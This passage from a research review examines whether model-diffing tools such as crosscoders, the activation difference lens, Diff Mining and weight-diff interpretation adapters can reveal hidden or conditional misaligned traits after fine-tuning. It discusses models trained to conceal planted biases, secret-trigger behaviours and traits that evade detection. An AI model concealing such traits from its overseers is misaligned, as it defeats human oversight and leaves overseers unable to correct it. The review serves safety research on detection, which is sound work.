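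One artefact, complete shrinkage, arises because the original crosscoders keep features sparse by penalising the lengths of their directions, which can shrink a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activations and the crosscoder minimises $(a-d)^2+\lambda d$ over lengths $d\ge 0$. The solution is $d=\max(0,\,a-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gets 0. The concept then looks unique to the chat model even though the base model has some of it.

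In the other artefact, latent decoupling, both models contain the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it in the base model from different features. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in the same direction.

Either artefact could make an intervention look more successful than it was. In a comparison of an undefended and a steered model, shrinkage would turn a weakly learned trait into a missing one. Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling, which asks how much of the supposedly missing feature helps to reconstruct the other model's activations:

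$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder labelled chat-only failed the check. A version that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, with no penalty on length, largely avoided both problems. It found chat-specific features for false information and for several kinds of refusal. For a defended model, the ratio would be more useful than the label because it measures how much of the undefended model's evil feature is also in the steered model.

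Crosscoders can also miss the changes from narrow fine-tuning altogether, which Kassem and colleagues trace to the training objective. A crosscoder may use only a limited number of features at a time, and it reduces its error most by spending them on common patterns that both models share. Small, rare changes seldom earn a place. Their variant reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a loss for failing to predict the activation difference itself:

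$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and the columns of each $W$ are their directions in that model. The crosscoder also trains on answers that each model wrote, which exaggerate the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment, and found features that induced or suppressed the trained behaviour when used for steering. If a standard crosscoder shows no evil feature after narrow fine-tuning, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't learn evil. The new variant is more sensitive, but all ten models were trained in the behaviour without a defence.

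### Average differences on unrelated text

The activation difference lens (ADL), the method of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needs no dictionary. It averages the differences at a middle layer over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. The researchers read the resulting vectors with three techniques:

- The logit lens applies the model's final step to the vector, the one that turns activations into word scores, and lists the highest-scoring words.
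- Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model produces.
- Steering adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions. The answers then tend to resemble the fine-tuning data.

The tests covered 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose fine-tuning had given them false beliefs, a secret word, a love of cats or emergent misalignment. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the model five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

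The success rate is lower for the kind of trait that preventative steering targets. Six of the models had emergent misalignment, and the agent reliably noticed misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of them from the readings alone. One reason is that the words mostly reveal the subject of the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "investments" and "high". A defended model trained on the same advice should produce many of the same words whether or not it became misaligned.

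The trace exists because the examples in a narrow dataset share something, and a model can lower its loss by representing it all the time. When the researchers replaced this constant component with the starting model's, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary text in two of the three models, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced it a lot, and with equal numbers, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. In one of the three models, the false beliefs also weakened.

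A more worrying result came from mixing ordinary conversations into the data that cause emergent misalignment. This weakened the readable trace but left most of the misalignment in place, so a weak trace isn't good evidence that the trait itself is weak.

ADL may be better at showing that a steered model counteracted a trait than at showing that it never learned the trait. Grant and colleagues computed the training loss on system prompts and questions as well as answers, so offsetting the steering vector could lower the loss throughout the text. ADL detects constant offsets best. If the steered model learned one, its average difference from the starting model should point away from evil even on unrelated text. Reversing the sign of that difference before translating it would help, because the usual readings list the words that a difference promotes.

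The same averaging hides conditional traits. A trait that adds $v$ to the activations on 1% of the texts adds only $0.01v$ to the average, and a constant offset of $-v$ would far outweigh it.

No published study appears to apply any of these tools both to a run with preventative steering or inoculation prompting and to the same run without it. The closest is an experiment with CAFT in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers trained three small models on documents containing false facts while projecting out the five average difference vectors at the middle layer, to remove the readable trace rather than an unwanted trait. The trace shrank modestly but remained substantial even with those directions blocked, and the agent's task became harder for only one of the three models. One possible reason is that training represented the subject of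 the documents in other directions.

### Shifts in the next word

*Diff Mining* works on the scores (logits) that a model gives to every possible next token. For a context $x$ and a token $w$, the method computes

$$\Delta^w(x)=\ell^w_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^w_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The method takes the 100 tokens with the largest increases in each context, counts how often each token appears in these lists across about 1,000 texts with 30 positions per text, and reports the most frequent ones. It found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio of ordinary text to training data tested, including two to one.

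The researchers also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases, which further training had taught it to conceal. One pass found words linked to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" matched a false belief that AI graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. This was impressive for a method given no hints, but it missed up to two thirds of the biases the model was known to have.

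Some misses depended on which text the researchers used. One planted bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and words for colours appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Another, about expressing probabilities as odds, appeared when they used a set of maths problems. A researcher who used only English web pages might have concluded that both biases were absent.

The method keeps only increases, so it won't show words that a steered model has learned to avoid unless the researcher reverses the subtraction. It also reports single words, so it is better suited to detecting a belief about chocolate than a trait that shows mainly in attitude.

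### Models that describe their own weight diffs

Diff Interpretation Tuning comes closest to reading the weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter that can be added to a fine-tuned model to make it answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They first made 4,760 rank-1 weight diffs, each of which caused a model to talk about a particular topic, but only after a secret three-digit code. They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of these diffs, installing each in turn, to make the model name the hidden topic when asked what it had been trained on. They tested the adapter on the other 100 diffs.

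In a second experiment, each diff came from 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, and the adapter learned to recover the headline. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B.

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The top-left score is encouraging for the study of conditional traits, because the adapter named topics that the model revealed only after the code, without seeing the code. It did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training. But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code itself, the adapters failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. Such an adapter might therefore reveal that a defended model has a conditional trait without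 revealing when the trait appears.

The low scores in the table show that an adapter is almost useless on a kind of diff it hasn't trained on, so its failure to mention evil in a steered model would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't learned it. Every hidden-topic diff also had a topic to report, so the adapter was never trained to answer that there was none. An adapter for this purpose would need training on labelled diffs from steered runs and from runs on clean data. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether their adapters respond to the weights or to the activations that the weights produce.

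### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

The strongest reason for caution comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who used seven training recipes to plant habits in two models with about 1 billion parameters. Six recipes fine-tuned the models on examples of the habit, documents about it, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh built the habit into an ordinary stage of the model's training. They adjusted the runs so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often when it was relevant. In other contexts, the models showed it 0.14% of the time on average.

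Habits that were equally strong in the models' behaviour were not equally readable. In one model, the probability that the logit lens gave at the last layer to words relevant to the submarine habit ranged from 0.034 to 0.687, depending on the recipe. Rewriting the training data synthetically generally made the same habit harder to read. Changing the order of the examples made little difference for the one habit tested, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the spread.

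Tests with activation oracles conflict with the earlier finding that adding unrelated data removes most of the trace. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons at equal proportions, adding unrelated data made the habit much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and about as easy in four. The earlier experiments didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant, so weaker learning may explain some of the lost trace.

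Distillation had the most consistent effect. The oracles' accuracy averaged 16.3% on models that learned a habit from another model's answers and 41.1% on directly trained models, even though the researchers again matched how often the habit appeared.

This is a serious problem for comparing defended and undefended runs, because the intervention itself changes the training recipe. A tool might find evil in the undefended model but not in the steered one, either because steering reduced the trait or because it left the trait in a form that is harder to read. The evidence is limited because the habits were harmless, the models were small, and the researchers did not test crosscoders, Diff Mining or Diff Interpretation Tuning. But there is no obvious reason those tools would avoid the problem.

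### What a missing feature is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative result should change one's mind. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before using the tool, that the defended model has the trait in some form. Let $s$ be the tool's detection rate, the share of models with the trait in which it finds the trait, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. If the tool finds nothing, the probability that the trait is there anyway is

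$$P(\text{trait}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table shows the results for some illustrative values. It uses a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is within the 2.7% to 6.4% range that Szablewski and colleagues estimated for activation oracles at one layer by judging models against the wrong habit.

| Detection rate | Trait 20% likely beforehand | 50% likely | 80% likely |
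|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 14% | 39% | 72% |
| 15% | 18% | 47% | 78% |

If a tool detects a trait 90% of the time when it is present, a negative result should lower an undecided person's estimate that the trait is present from 50% to about 10%. A negative result from a tool with a 15% detection rate should barely change that estimate.

The lower rows are probably closer to the real situation. A defended model has usually scored low for the trait on ordinary tests before anyone runs a diffing tool on it, so a strong, unconditional trait is unlikely. That leaves mostly weak or conditional traits. A tool's 90% success on models that plainly show a behaviour is little evidence that it would detect these.

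Using several tools helps only if they miss different things. If there is an even chance that a model learned a trait, and two tools each have a 90% detection rate and make independent errors, two negative results reduce that chance to about 1%. But if both tools average over the same unrelated text, both will tend to miss a trait that this text doesn't trigger, and the second result adds almost no evidence.

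### Measuring the detection rate

The remedy is to test the tool on models known to have the trait, starting with the undefended run. If the tool doesn't find evil there, its failure to find evil in the steered model isn't evidence that the model didn't learn it.

A researcher could next train undefended models on different mixtures of evil and clean answers to the same questions, measure how evil each model becomes, and record where the tool stops finding the trait. Suppose the tool finds evil in every model that scores above 10 and in none that scores below 5. A negative result on a steered model that scores 1.3 would then add nothing to the behavioural test. To be useful, the tool has to detect a trait too weak to show in ordinary answers.

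Some of the graded models should come from steered runs, because the training method affects how easily the tool can detect the trait. The series of models that Grant and colleagues steered at increasing strengths in the capitals experiment would be suitable. If the tool stops detecting the trait at a higher score in these models than in undefended ones, steering has made the trait harder to detect.

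The last control is a model trained to give evil answers under one system prompt and clean answers under all others. The researcher should run the tool first on text without that prompt, as would happen if the condition were unknown, and then on text with it, to check that the tool can detect the trait at all.

These controls require many runs. If a tool finds the trait in all $n$ independent control models, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. With ten successes out of ten, the limit is only about 74%, and raising it to 90% takes 29 out of 29.

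### Rebuilding the difference from named parts

Constructive model diffing sets a stricter test. Its aim is to reproduce the difference between two models from components that a researcher can name, and to measure how much of the behaviour returns. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used it to study what models learn when training teaches them to reason at length. They worked in three steps:

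1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, according to its activations. Checking an intermediate result and backtracking are typical examples of such reasoning steps.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

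They then measured how far this hybrid closed the gap in test performance:

$$R=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, $R$ averaged about 76%, although the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained on another model's reasoning, $R$ averaged 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas training on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. The high figure is more informative than the low one, which may only mean that the chosen components were a poor fit. But the 76% also needs qualifying, because the hybrid relies on the reasoning model throughout to decide when to steer.

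No one seems to have tried the following test on a defended model. A researcher would train the starting model on clean answers in the same style and add a constant vector that points away from evil. The resulting model would contain no learned evil, so it would show how the steered model would behave if it had learned only the style and an offset. If this model scored near 0 for evil where the steered model still scored about 33, the steered model must have learned something else that produces evil answers.

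A close match between the construction and the steered model would be much stronger evidence against an undetected trait than an empty list of features, because a hidden trait would have to leave every tested behaviour unchanged. However, a conditional trait that never appears during testing doesn't lower $R$, so the tests need to include the training system prompt and other likely cues.
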